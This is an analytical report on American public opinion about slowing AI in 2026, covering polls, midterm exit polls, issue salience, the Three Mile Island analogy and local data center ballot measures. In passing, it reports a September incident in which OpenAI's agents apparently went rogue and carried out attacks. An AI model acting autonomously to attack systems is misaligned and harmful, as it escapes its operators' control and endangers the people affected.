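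AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of several goals without making them choose among them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The China argument therefore does not seem strong enough to overturn the majority, at least before a well-funded campaign has used it. An international agreement would be one way to slow AI without falling behind, but in May Fox News found voters almost evenly split, with 51 percent in favor of coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent in favor of acting alone.

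None of these questions asks people to give up anything of their own, such as a pay rise or a better product. The Future of Life Institute's poll hints at how such sacrifices could weaken support for a slowdown. Eighty-three percent of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while no listed risk persuaded more than 64 percent that developers should hold back. For superhuman AI, 67 percent accepted the leading benefit and 66 percent the leading risk. Supporters of a slowdown already accept much of what opponents would tell them about medicine. A campaign about delayed cures might therefore reduce support more than one about China, and pollsters could test this by describing a cure that a pause would postpone.

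British evidence suggests a similar limit. *UK Compass* made 2,774 UK adults choose between safety and economic opportunity on six AI policies. On four of them, including child safety and independent oversight, majorities of between three to one and seven to one supported regulation. On the other two, digital identity and access to health service data, opinion was almost evenly split. People may have found it easiest to picture a benefit to themselves from these two, though the study did not isolate that cause.

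Navigator Research, an American polling project, tested rival arguments about data centers. People first read a case for building more of them, based on jobs, growth and competition with China. One reply was that construction was acceptable but must come with protections for consumers and the environment, and another was that it should be slowed or stopped. The first reply did better by 40 points. The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern. In its polling, 57 percent preferred no local data center to one without AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred none to one with safeguards. In each comparison, many people who seem to oppose development accept it when it comes with protections.

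### Choosing between candidates

The most direct way to test whether a candidate's position on AI changes votes would be an experiment with made-up candidates. Researchers would show people pairs of candidates whose party, economic plans and position on AI varied at random, and ask which they would vote for. Because of the randomization, any difference in support between candidates who favor slowing AI and otherwise similar ones who don't must come from that position. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so there is no reliable estimate of the effect.

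*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the method to AI policy. Respondents compared pairs of regulatory proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with three pairs on each subject. Among other features, the proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, and in whether government authorities or technology firms would be in charge. An experiment of this kind can separate the appeal of a rule from the appeal of whoever enforces it, but it cannot show whether people would stop supporting their party's candidate to get that rule.

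The closest evidence on whether AI would affect voters' choice of candidate is an ordinary poll question in Public Citizen's memo. Seventy-six percent of voters, including 71 percent of Republicans, said they would prefer a candidate in their district who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. Respondents were given an argument for only one side and told nothing about the candidates' parties or other positions. The question was also about regulation, which is far more popular than a halt. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many votes a promise to slow AI would win.

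Even a good experiment would probably overstate the effect, since participants read each candidate's position just before choosing. In a real race, many voters would never learn those positions, and Robison's work on issue importance suggests that caring about an issue does little to change that. Researchers could make the test more realistic by having some candidates promise safety standards instead of a pause and pairing others with attack ads about China or delayed cures. Campaigns could still use a 2027 result in 2028.

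### What people are afraid of

In April, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were about a long list of possible effects of AI, and asked about the end of the human race in a separate question.

| Possible result | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
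| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 72% |
| Help for criminals | 39% | 69% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Nearer harms clearly came first in April. Comparing this survey with Pew's from February also gives a rough minimum for how much of the wish to slow AI these harms explain. If 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 45 percent had any concern about extinction, then at least 18 percent wanted it slower for other reasons. That is more than a quarter of those who thought it too fast. The real share is probably larger, because many people who worry a little about extinction will worry more about something else.

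By September the fear of catastrophe seemed much more common. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38 percent of all adults were very concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure of 63 percent. The warnings from AI companies that month may have alarmed people, but the questions also differed. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with. Only repeating YouGov's question could show how much of the increase was real.

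Even in September, 52 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people but wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

Laws on fraud and personal data could satisfy people worried about deepfakes or privacy without slowing AI. Fear of losing control of AI leads more directly to support for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job loss, and imagined self-driving trucks running day and night on his interstate. He might welcome a general limit on AI, but a rule on self-driving trucks would help him sooner.

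Few people had lost work or pay to AI by the spring. In YouGov's survey, 64 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36 percent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. Just 2 percent said this had already happened to them, and 74 percent knew nobody it had happened to. If AI layoffs spread before 2028, many voters who now only expect harm from AI would have a personal reason to act.

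## How much AI weighs in the vote compared with other issues

Surveys of the November 2026 midterms gave very different estimates of how much AI mattered. In NBC News's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1 percent. The pollsters asked different questions, so both results are probably accurate, but the lower figure is a better guide to how many votes AI could change.

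### How pollsters measure salience

The most demanding method is an open question, which people answer in their own words. In July, 2,779 registered voters told Pew which issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Twenty-nine percent named something economic, and about half of those mentioned the cost of living. Government ethics followed at 9 percent and immigration at 7. Fewer than 4 percent named AI.

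This wording might even have favored a new issue that candidates were neglecting. In the same survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, compared with 33 percent or fewer on each of the other eleven policies. Many people therefore had a reason to want to hear more about AI, but few asked for it.

Open-ended questions only record what comes to mind first. Pollsters also sort the answers into categories, which can hide concern about AI. Someone who blames a data center for their electricity bill may answer "the cost of living", and a programmer afraid of a layoff may answer "jobs".

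A list of issues reminds poll respondents of ones they might not have thought of, but they still have to choose among them. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked their top two issues out of 16. One percent put AI first and 3 percent put it second, compared with 29 and 17 percent for the cost of living. These results don't distinguish voters who would rank AI third from those who never think about it.

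A method called MaxDiff measures issues in the middle and lower ranks better. People see a few issues at a time, pick the most and least important, and repeat the task with other combinations until researchers can rank the whole list. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a study for a climate coalition.

Pollsters can also ask people to rate each issue separately, as NBC's exit poll did, so that people can call one issue important without ranking another lower. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) lists the results.

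| Issue | Crucial or major factor in the vote |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

The five figures add up to 382 percent, so if everyone rated all five issues, the average voter called nearly four of them crucial or major. A voter could easily be among the 56 percent without ranking AI near the top.

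The 56 percent is made up of 23 percent who chose the stronger answer, "crucial", and 33 percent who chose "major". In the Associated Press's version of the exit poll, about one in four voters called AI data centers crucial. Roughly half said the same of the cost of living and of corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose Trump* (2026).

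### One survey behind several exit polls

NBC, CBS and the Associated Press all published exit poll results showing about three-quarters of voters opposed to a data center in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes AI data centers as a major factor for over half of voters.

But this agreement adds no evidence, because the three organizations used the same survey. The research firm SSRS (2026) conducted its Voter Poll for all three and for ABC, CNN, Fox News and MS NOW. NBC's 23 percent and the Associated Press's "about one in four" are almost certainly the same number, rounded differently.

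The shared survey is at least very large. WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a plan for about 75,000 interviews across all 50 states, from October 22 to Election Day, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) puts the election-night total at about 80,000 voters. Verasight (2026) supplied 52,414 interviews with registered voters.

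Around Election Day, interviewers recontacted respondents who had not voted when first interviewed to confirm their choices, and SSRS then weighted the answers to match the actual result, according to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026). Some online participants had joined through advertising instead of random selection, which can distort a sample. But with this many interviews, chance cannot explain the gap between 56 percent and the 1 to 3 percent in other polls, and recruitment bias is very unlikely to be large enough to explain it.

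A separate exit poll, by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). The poll measured which party voters preferred on the issue, and even an advantage that large can move very few votes if hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on data centers.

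CBS News (2026) found that opponents of data centers mostly voted Democratic, both nationally and in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after a campaign in which data centers were an issue. This is weak evidence that the issue changed votes. In the national exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, compared with 62 percent of Republicans, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if nobody had changed their vote over it.

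### The TrueDot experiment

Pollsters can change how important an issue appears by letting people say that it had no influence. TrueDot showed this in a survey, dated October 29, of 1,952 registered voters. OpenAI, which relies on data centers, paid for the survey.

TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in this second half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote.

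The versions were assigned at random, so the two halves should have been alike in other ways. Their results differed by 24 points. With about 976 people in each half, chance alone would produce a difference of more than about four points only one time in twenty.

This is likely because "how much did it influence you?" assumes some influence. People who had never thought about data centers had to reject that assumption to answer correctly, and many probably chose a middling answer instead. A yes-or-no question makes it easy to answer "no", but it may also miss some people the issue influenced slightly, so the true share could be somewhat above 33 percent.

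The exit poll probably had a similar problem, since it also asked voters to rate how much an issue mattered. If its wording inflated the answers by the same proportion, the 56 percent would fall to about 32, and the 23 percent who said "crucial" to about 13. This correction is very rough, because the two surveys offered different answer choices and TrueDot asked about candidates' positions instead of the issue itself.

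When TrueDot asked people for the single most important issue in their vote, 3 percent named data centers, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI's money probably doesn't explain the low figure. According to the magazine Reason, an October NBC poll, separate from the exit poll, also found that 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

How far the issue can move a result depends on the share of voters who decide on it, which none of these figures measures. The 3 percent leaves out people who care most about prices but choose on data centers because they see no difference between the candidates on prices. The 33 percent includes many who would have voted the same way regardless. If both candidates opposed data centers, even voters who cared a great deal about the issue could truthfully say that the candidates' positions had not influenced them.

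A better question would be whether voters would have switched candidates if the two had traded positions on AI. Without that answer, a reasonable guess is that 1 to 3 percent of voters vote mainly on AI or data centers. Under the assumptions in the earlier vote-shift example, a group that size would move the margin between two candidates by about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

### AI, data centers and slowing AI

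| Survey in 2026 | Subject | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Artificial intelligence | First choice among 16 issues | 1% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Any issue | Open question | AI below 4% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers | Most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| Voter Poll, November | AI data centers | Crucial or major factor | 56% |
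| Cygnal, after the election | AI | What drove the vote | 1% |

None of these surveys asked how much slowing AI mattered to people's votes. Even the exit poll may be weak evidence of how voters feel about AI in general. Lundry words NBC's item as "AI and data centers", but CBS, Reason and the Associated Press's results all refer to "AI data centers". If people were rating data centers, the 56 percent includes many who worry about their electricity bills but don't object to more capable AI.

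TrueDot's results suggest that many people worry about data centers for reasons other than AI. Asked what worried them about data centers, 23 percent of respondents named higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the electric grid and 13 percent water use. If the 3 percent of voters who put data centers first had the same worries as everyone else, only about one voter in 200 voted mainly on data centers because of AI itself.

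But voters may not separate AI from data centers as clearly as pollsters do. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the facilities would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told Mills that voters were angry less about any one thing AI did than about a world "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. A voter who feels this way might say they oppose a data center because of their electricity bill, but also support slowing AI if a candidate proposed it.

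Reason makes a related argument that rankings understate the issue. Voters' main objection to data centers is that they could raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the top concern in the same NBC poll that had data centers at 3 percent. Anger about data centers may therefore have added to concern about the cost of living. This is plausible, but it is a better argument for promising cheaper electricity than for promising slower AI. A candidate who made technology companies pay for their own power could satisfy these voters without slowing AI.

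People also want action on issues that did not decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, AI companies and data centers came up alongside health insurers and drug companies. In TrueDot's survey, 10 percent picked data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, about three times the share who called them the most important issue in their vote. By comparison, 38 percent picked the economy and 27 percent picked grocery costs. Winning candidates could read such results as permission to regulate AI, but they would have little reason to fear losing their seats if they didn't.

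### Salience before and after September 2026

Public attention to AI grew quickly before the election. Two years earlier, few people had heard of a data center, according to the Associated Press' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026). In surveys by the Rainey Center, the share of voters who were "very aware" of data centers rose from 37 percent in February 2026 to 42 percent in March and 45 percent in May.

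By June, news coverage had made AI familiar to voters, but AI was not a common reason to choose a candidate. In a survey of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies (2026), 48 percent had heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 percent for health care costs. But in Echelon's survey from the same month, 13 percent chose health care as one of their top two issues, and 4 percent chose AI.

Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year before. Blue Rose Research found in March that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue it tracked. AI still ranked 30th because it had started so low.

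Few pollsters measured salience in the same way more than once. Echelon did not include AI in its *February 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), so its June figure cannot be compared with an earlier one. Reason reasonably assumes that nobody would have named data centers as a top issue in 2024, which would make the 3 percent recorded in October 2026 a rapid rise.

In September, Amodei's warning and the news of OpenAI's rogue agents gave AI its most alarming publicity so far. Before then, 1 percent of voters had picked AI as their top issue from Echelon's list. Afterward, the comparable figures were 3 percent in the NBC and TrueDot polls and 1 percent in Cygnal's. The questions differed, so wording alone could explain a change this small. A jump of ten points or more would probably have shown up despite those differences, so the September events do not seem to have made AI a leading issue.

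The warnings may have had more effect on fear. Quinnipiac's late September poll found far more concern about human survival than spring surveys had, though the questions were worded differently. But a voter can take such a warning seriously and still vote on grocery prices. Opposition to President Trump also left less room for other issues. About four in ten voters told the Associated Press that they meant their vote for Congress to oppose him.

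Pollsters finished all of these surveys by about a week after the election, so the results cannot reflect events later in November.

Job losses had probably not yet had a measurable effect either. In YouGov's April survey, 2 percent of workers had lost work or pay to AI. Even if all of them had voted on AI, they would have added less than 2 points to the share of the electorate doing so, and some would have told a pollster that their main issue was jobs. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared for their new careers, which suggests that worry about work could spread well beyond the people who lose it. Pollsters could detect this by asking people who name jobs as their main issue whether AI is part of the reason.

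If the share naming AI data centers as their top issue really rose from zero to 3 percent in two years, another increase of the same size would bring it to about 6 percent by November 2028. Doubling every year would bring it to 12 percent. Under the earlier assumptions, overturning a five-point lead would require a share of about 14 percent, and all of those people would have to want AI slowed or oppose a slowdown, not just worry about electricity. Steady growth could make AI matter in close races by 2028, but probably not in most others.

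Some issues have risen far faster. Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem since the 1930s, and almost nobody named terrorism in the summer of 2001. In October, after the attacks of September 11, 46 percent did. In April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic's first lockdowns, 45 percent named the coronavirus. Unlike the September 2026 incident, which hurt nobody, both events killed thousands of Americans in a short time, and the pandemic also changed nearly everyone's daily life.

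### The issue-attention cycle

A fast rise in public attention may also be brief. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs argued that attention to most domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle. At first, experts worry about a problem but the public pays little attention. Then a dramatic event or a campaign alarms people, who feel confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. Next, they learn what a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Interest then falls as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored. In the last stage, another issue has replaced the problem, which gets only occasional bursts of attention.

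AI in late 2026 looks like an issue in the second stage. Most voters want it slowed, but few have heard a well-funded campaign describe the downsides of slowing it. Polls on rival arguments suggest that support might weaken in the next stage, since people highly value the cures AI might bring and often accept development with safeguards instead of a halt.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the whole cycle if most people did not suffer from the problem, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from what caused it, and it was not exciting enough to hold attention for long. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well for now. Few Americans have lost work to it, more than a billion people use it, and powerful companies profit from it.

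The last condition fits AI less well, because AI systems gain new abilities every few months, and each new ability or accident can restart news coverage. A problem like poverty changes slowly and soon stops being news. If AI layoffs became common, the first condition would no longer hold, because much of the public would be suffering from the problem directly.

Downs expected concern about the environment to last longer than concern about most issues. Pollution was visible, it threatened almost everyone, and people could blame it on a small number of rich and powerful companies. Data centers make a good political target for the same reasons. More capable AI is much harder to see, so public attention could stay on the data centers while the systems inside them keep improving.

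The cycle is also only a description. It doesn't predict how long a stage will last, so it is hard to disprove and of limited use for a question about dates. If the alarmed stage lasts until November 2028, a decline in interest in 2030 would matter little to anyone who expects the most capable systems before then.

Downs also pointed out that agencies and programs created while interest is high tend to survive after it fades. Supporters of slowing AI may therefore need only one period of intense attention, if Congress passes a binding law during that period.

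### Focusing events and Three Mile Island

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue up the public agenda. John Kingdon popularized the idea in a 1984 book on how the US government chooses which problems to work on. Thomas Birkland later gave it a stricter definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause harm or point to greater harm in the future, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of the event at about the same time.

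The September incident meets only part of this definition. The attacks by OpenAI's agents were sudden and pointed to greater harm, but the public learned of them afterward from a company and its competitors, and saw no victims or damage. An AI-run cyberattack that shut down hospitals in one state for a week would come much closer to meeting it.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, mainly by tracking what Congress discussed afterward. He found that an event's effect depended heavily on whether organized groups were ready to use it. Environmental groups had spent years pressing for stronger rules on oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. After more than a decade of deadlock, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about 17 months after the spill. A similar response on AI would be fast enough to matter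 even on fairly short timelines.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is closer to what an early AI disaster might look like, because it frightened the whole country but did little physical harm outside the plant. On March 28, a stuck valve and operator mistakes at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant let cooling water escape, and part of the reactor's core melted. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. The reactor released little radiation. Supporters of nuclear power could say the safety systems had worked, while opponents could say the country had been lucky.

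The accident had a large effect on public opinion. In 1977, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear power plants, according to a poll by CBS News and The New York Times. In April 1979, just after the accident, 46 percent did. That year, tens of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in Washington, and larger crowds gathered in New York.

The effect on elections was much smaller. Governor Jerry Brown of California campaigned against nuclear power in the 1980 Democratic presidential primaries and dropped out in early April after poor results. Barry Commoner, an environmental scientist who ran against nuclear power in the general election, got about 0.3 percent of the vote. Ronald Reagan, who favored nuclear power, won easily in a year when voters were worried about inflation and the hostages in Iran. In Maine, where people could vote on nuclear power separately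 in September 1980, about 59 percent rejected a measure to close the state's only nuclear plant, giving more weight to the cost of losing a working power station than to the fear of accidents.

Nuclear power still slowed, mostly because of regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. It then required better operator training, control room changes and evacuation plans, which added to the cost and delay of plants under construction. Congress did less, and in November 1979 the House voted down a temporary moratorium on new construction permits. It is hard to say how much of the later decline came from the accident, because utilities were already canceling reactor orders as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

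The commission could act within days because it already had the power to refuse a license. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, so after a similar accident Congress would first have to pass a law, or the president would have to find authority in an existing one. Public pressure would have to last through that process, when the people most alarmed by the accident may be losing interest. By contrast, Germany's government decided within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident to close the country's reactors.

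The timing of an accident would matter too. Three Mile Island came 19 months before the 1980 election, long enough for other problems to replace it. An AI accident in April 2027 would come just as long before the November 2028 election. One in the summer of 2028 would be fresh in voters' minds, but candidates would have only a few months to take clear positions on slowing AI, and most primaries would already be over.

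## What the local votes on data centers show

In 1980, Maine voters decided in a separate ballot question to keep a nuclear plant open. On November 3, 2026, voters in parts of ten states decided on data centers in the same way, and restricted or rejected them almost everywhere. Voters there almost certainly opposed data centers, but it is much less clear whether they were voting against AI.

### Counting the measures

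Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Lundry, whose polling firm ran its own tracker, counted 47 measures, and the side favoring restriction won 46. Both counts included 21 measures in Ohio.

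Much of the gap seems to come from Maine. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia found three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Lundry found seven, as did The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, which also lists a permanent ban in North Berwick. This difference accounts for four of the six missing measures. Small Maine towns are easy to overlook because the state does not publish results for local questions. Redbud Consulting had to get each count from the town itself for its tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The other two missing measures are probably also from small places, or are borderline cases.

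Lundry counted a yes to a ban and a no to a rezoning as votes against data centers. That side won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes, and about 77 percent in the median measure. Some voters had several measures on their ballot, so the number of people who voted was smaller. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the two previous midterms, so even 260,000 people would be about a quarter of 1 percent of a national electorate.

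| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centers to post a bond before getting a tax break, and passed with 87 percent of the vote.

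Voters were almost as willing to stop a project as to express disapproval in an advisory vote, so the landslides were not merely symbolic. Support for restrictions was lower when the question was about procedure. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses a lot of power or water, but only 55 percent of voters approved the rule. Measures that named data centers averaged 76 percent for restriction, compared with 64 percent for those that did not. Lundry concludes that voters say no to a data center they can picture. The groups of measures are small, and all seven moratoriums were in Maine, so some of these differences may reflect the towns rather than the questions. Still, a cap on computing power is at least as abstract as a rule about public hearings, so a campaign for a cap might do much worse than a campaign against a specific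 data center.

### Wilmington, Alhambra and Harwood

In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a public vote and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn each of the four rezonings. Although they were no longer stopping a particular project, they had a practical reason to vote, because the new zoning would have let another developer try to build there.

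Alhambra, a city of 80,000 outside Los Angeles, already had a ban. With some ballots still uncounted when Lundry wrote, 83 percent had voted to lock it in. Neighboring Monterey Park had passed a similar measure in June. Amy Wong, a local campaigner there, told Governing that future councils could not overturn the ban even if developers paid to elect friendlier members. The measure had no formal opposition. The developer had withdrawn in March and said it would stay out of the ballot campaign.

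Restriction lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. Applied Digital was already building a data center there. A campaigner told Rogelberg for *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026) that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. The mayor had earlier signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. The measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved other large developments of any kind, but it would not have affected the Applied Digital project.

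The mayor argued that these steps would cost too much for such a small city and could affect other businesses. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that a coalition including the regional chamber of commerce paid for mailers urging a no vote. Michael Swartz, who championed the measure, complained that the official ballot summary made it sound burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no himself if he had known only the summary.

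The Harwood vote is therefore poor evidence that the town likes data centers. It may better show how a restriction fares when someone campaigns against it and voters hear what it would cost. But procedural rules did badly elsewhere too, so the result in one town isn't enough to tell how much the campaign mattered.

### What votes of this kind can show

The ballot measures have a big advantage over polls as evidence, because most had legal consequences. Voters also did not have to give up their preferred party or economic plan to oppose a data center. Restrictions on data centers won whether that took a yes or a no vote, so a habit of voting yes cannot explain the results.

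A large margin for one measure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Voters in Wiscasset, Maine, passed a data center moratorium by 1,363 to 712, or 66 percent, according to Boothbay Register's *Wiscasset voting* (2026). On the same ballot, a fire department cost recovery ordinance got 64 percent, a moratorium on certain rent increases at mobile home parks got 61 percent, and the school budget got 60 percent. The data center moratorium was the most popular of these, but not by much. Wiscasset voters may simply have been inclined to approve measures. That inclination could not have helped restriction in places like Wilmington, where restricting data centers meant voting no.

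The towns that voted were also self-selected. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), so those measures came from places where opponents were numerous and organized enough to collect signatures. Some towns that didn't vote also had opposition. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners gathered about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and the question never reached voters. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

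Selection probably widened the margins without creating the majorities. In October, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to a Bowling Green State University poll cited in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Many of the towns that voted had similar results, and about three-quarters of voters in the national exit poll opposed a data center in their own community.

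A harder problem is that the local votes don't show whether people would accept waiting longer for better AI. A town that refuses a data center may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use AI systems that run elsewhere. A national slowdown would also delay better systems, including any medical advances they brought.

### Electricity bills, AI itself or something wider

Lundry reads the midterms as an election about affordability, with data centers as the visible part of that issue. A town can vote down a data center that residents expect to raise their power bills, but it has no such vote on grocery prices. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their power bills. Jamil Davis, an organizer who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers.

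David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns of AI's risks, disagrees. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), he argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself. His main evidence is polling, such as a survey in which 70 percent of Democrats supported American AI companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Such polls make it likely that many people who voted against data centers would also accept a pause, but they do not show that wanting a pause was why they voted that way. Krueger thinks a data center moratorium is not enough, and wants to stop production of the chips used to train AI.

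Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, takes a position between the two. At a post-election webinar that Mills covered, he warned against dismissing worries about bills and water as irrational, but argued that wider anxiety about AI also affected how voters saw data centers. He traced some of that anxiety to old distrust of social media companies and some to AI executives' warnings about job losses.

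The worries that voters named in TrueDot's survey fit Lundry's reading best. Voters named electricity bills (23 percent), grid strain and water use, taken together, more than three times as often as harms from AI (15 percent).

But neither worries about bills nor worries about AI were essential to the results. Suppose the people who voted for restriction had the same worries as TrueDot's sample. If all those worried about AI harms had switched sides, restriction would still have won the median measure, with about 65 percent of the vote instead of 77. If all those worried about bills had switched instead, it would have won with about 59 percent.

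Another test is whether opposition depends on distance, since someone who opposes data centers in order to slow AI has as much reason to oppose a distant one as a local one. In October, Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers in three locations. Voters split evenly, 40 percent to 40 percent, on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed one in their own town (New Jersey Globe, *65% of N.J. voters oppose data centers in their hometowns, poll says*, 2026).

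At least 25 percent of these voters opposed a data center in their town but not in the country generally. They make up more than a third of the local opponents, and a wish to slow AI is unlikely to be their main reason. The 13-point rise in opposition from state to town looks more like a reaction to noise, traffic and lost farmland than to electricity bills, since a data center in the next county can raise power prices about as much as one in town. Bills could explain more of the 12-point rise from country to state.

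That leaves the 40 percent who opposed data centers even nationally. Some of them may want AI slowed, and others may object to the pollution or dislike technology companies. In a separate Stockton survey in April, *AI and Data Centers* (Stockton University, 2026), 41 percent of respondents thought society's growing use of AI would make their lives worse. The two figures are almost equal, but separate surveys can't establish whether the people who oppose data centers are the same people who expect AI to make their lives worse.

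Another New Jersey poll found that distance had a smaller effect. In the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026), 72 percent opposed a data center in their own town and 62 percent opposed one anywhere in the state. Strong opposition differed more, at 54 percent for their own town and 39 percent for the state. Rutgers did not ask about the country as a whole, where Stockton found opposition weakest.

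The Rutgers poll also gives Persily some support. More residents thought AI had a positive effect on their daily lives than a negative one, by 30 percent to 21, but more thought its effect was negative on jobs, by 43 percent to 14, and on the environment, by 48 to 12. Someone who already expects AI to harm other people may be quicker to believe that a data center will raise their bill, and may then tell a pollster only about the bill. Persily's reading is therefore plausible but hard to test by asking people for their reasons. Researchers could learn more by telling randomly assigned groups about the same building, with identical power and water use, but calling it an AI data center, a center for banking records or a factory, since any extra opposition to the AI data center would come from AI.

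Some of the anger was about politicians ignoring voters and about subsidies for data centers. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, and 23 percent cited the data centers themselves. An El Paso organizer told Ruddock for *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that rural Texans saw the same officials closing schools and giving billions to data centers. Public hearings or an end to tax breaks could satisfy many of these voters. The local results are much stronger evidence of demand for such measures than for a pause on AI.

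### Does local opposition become national policy?

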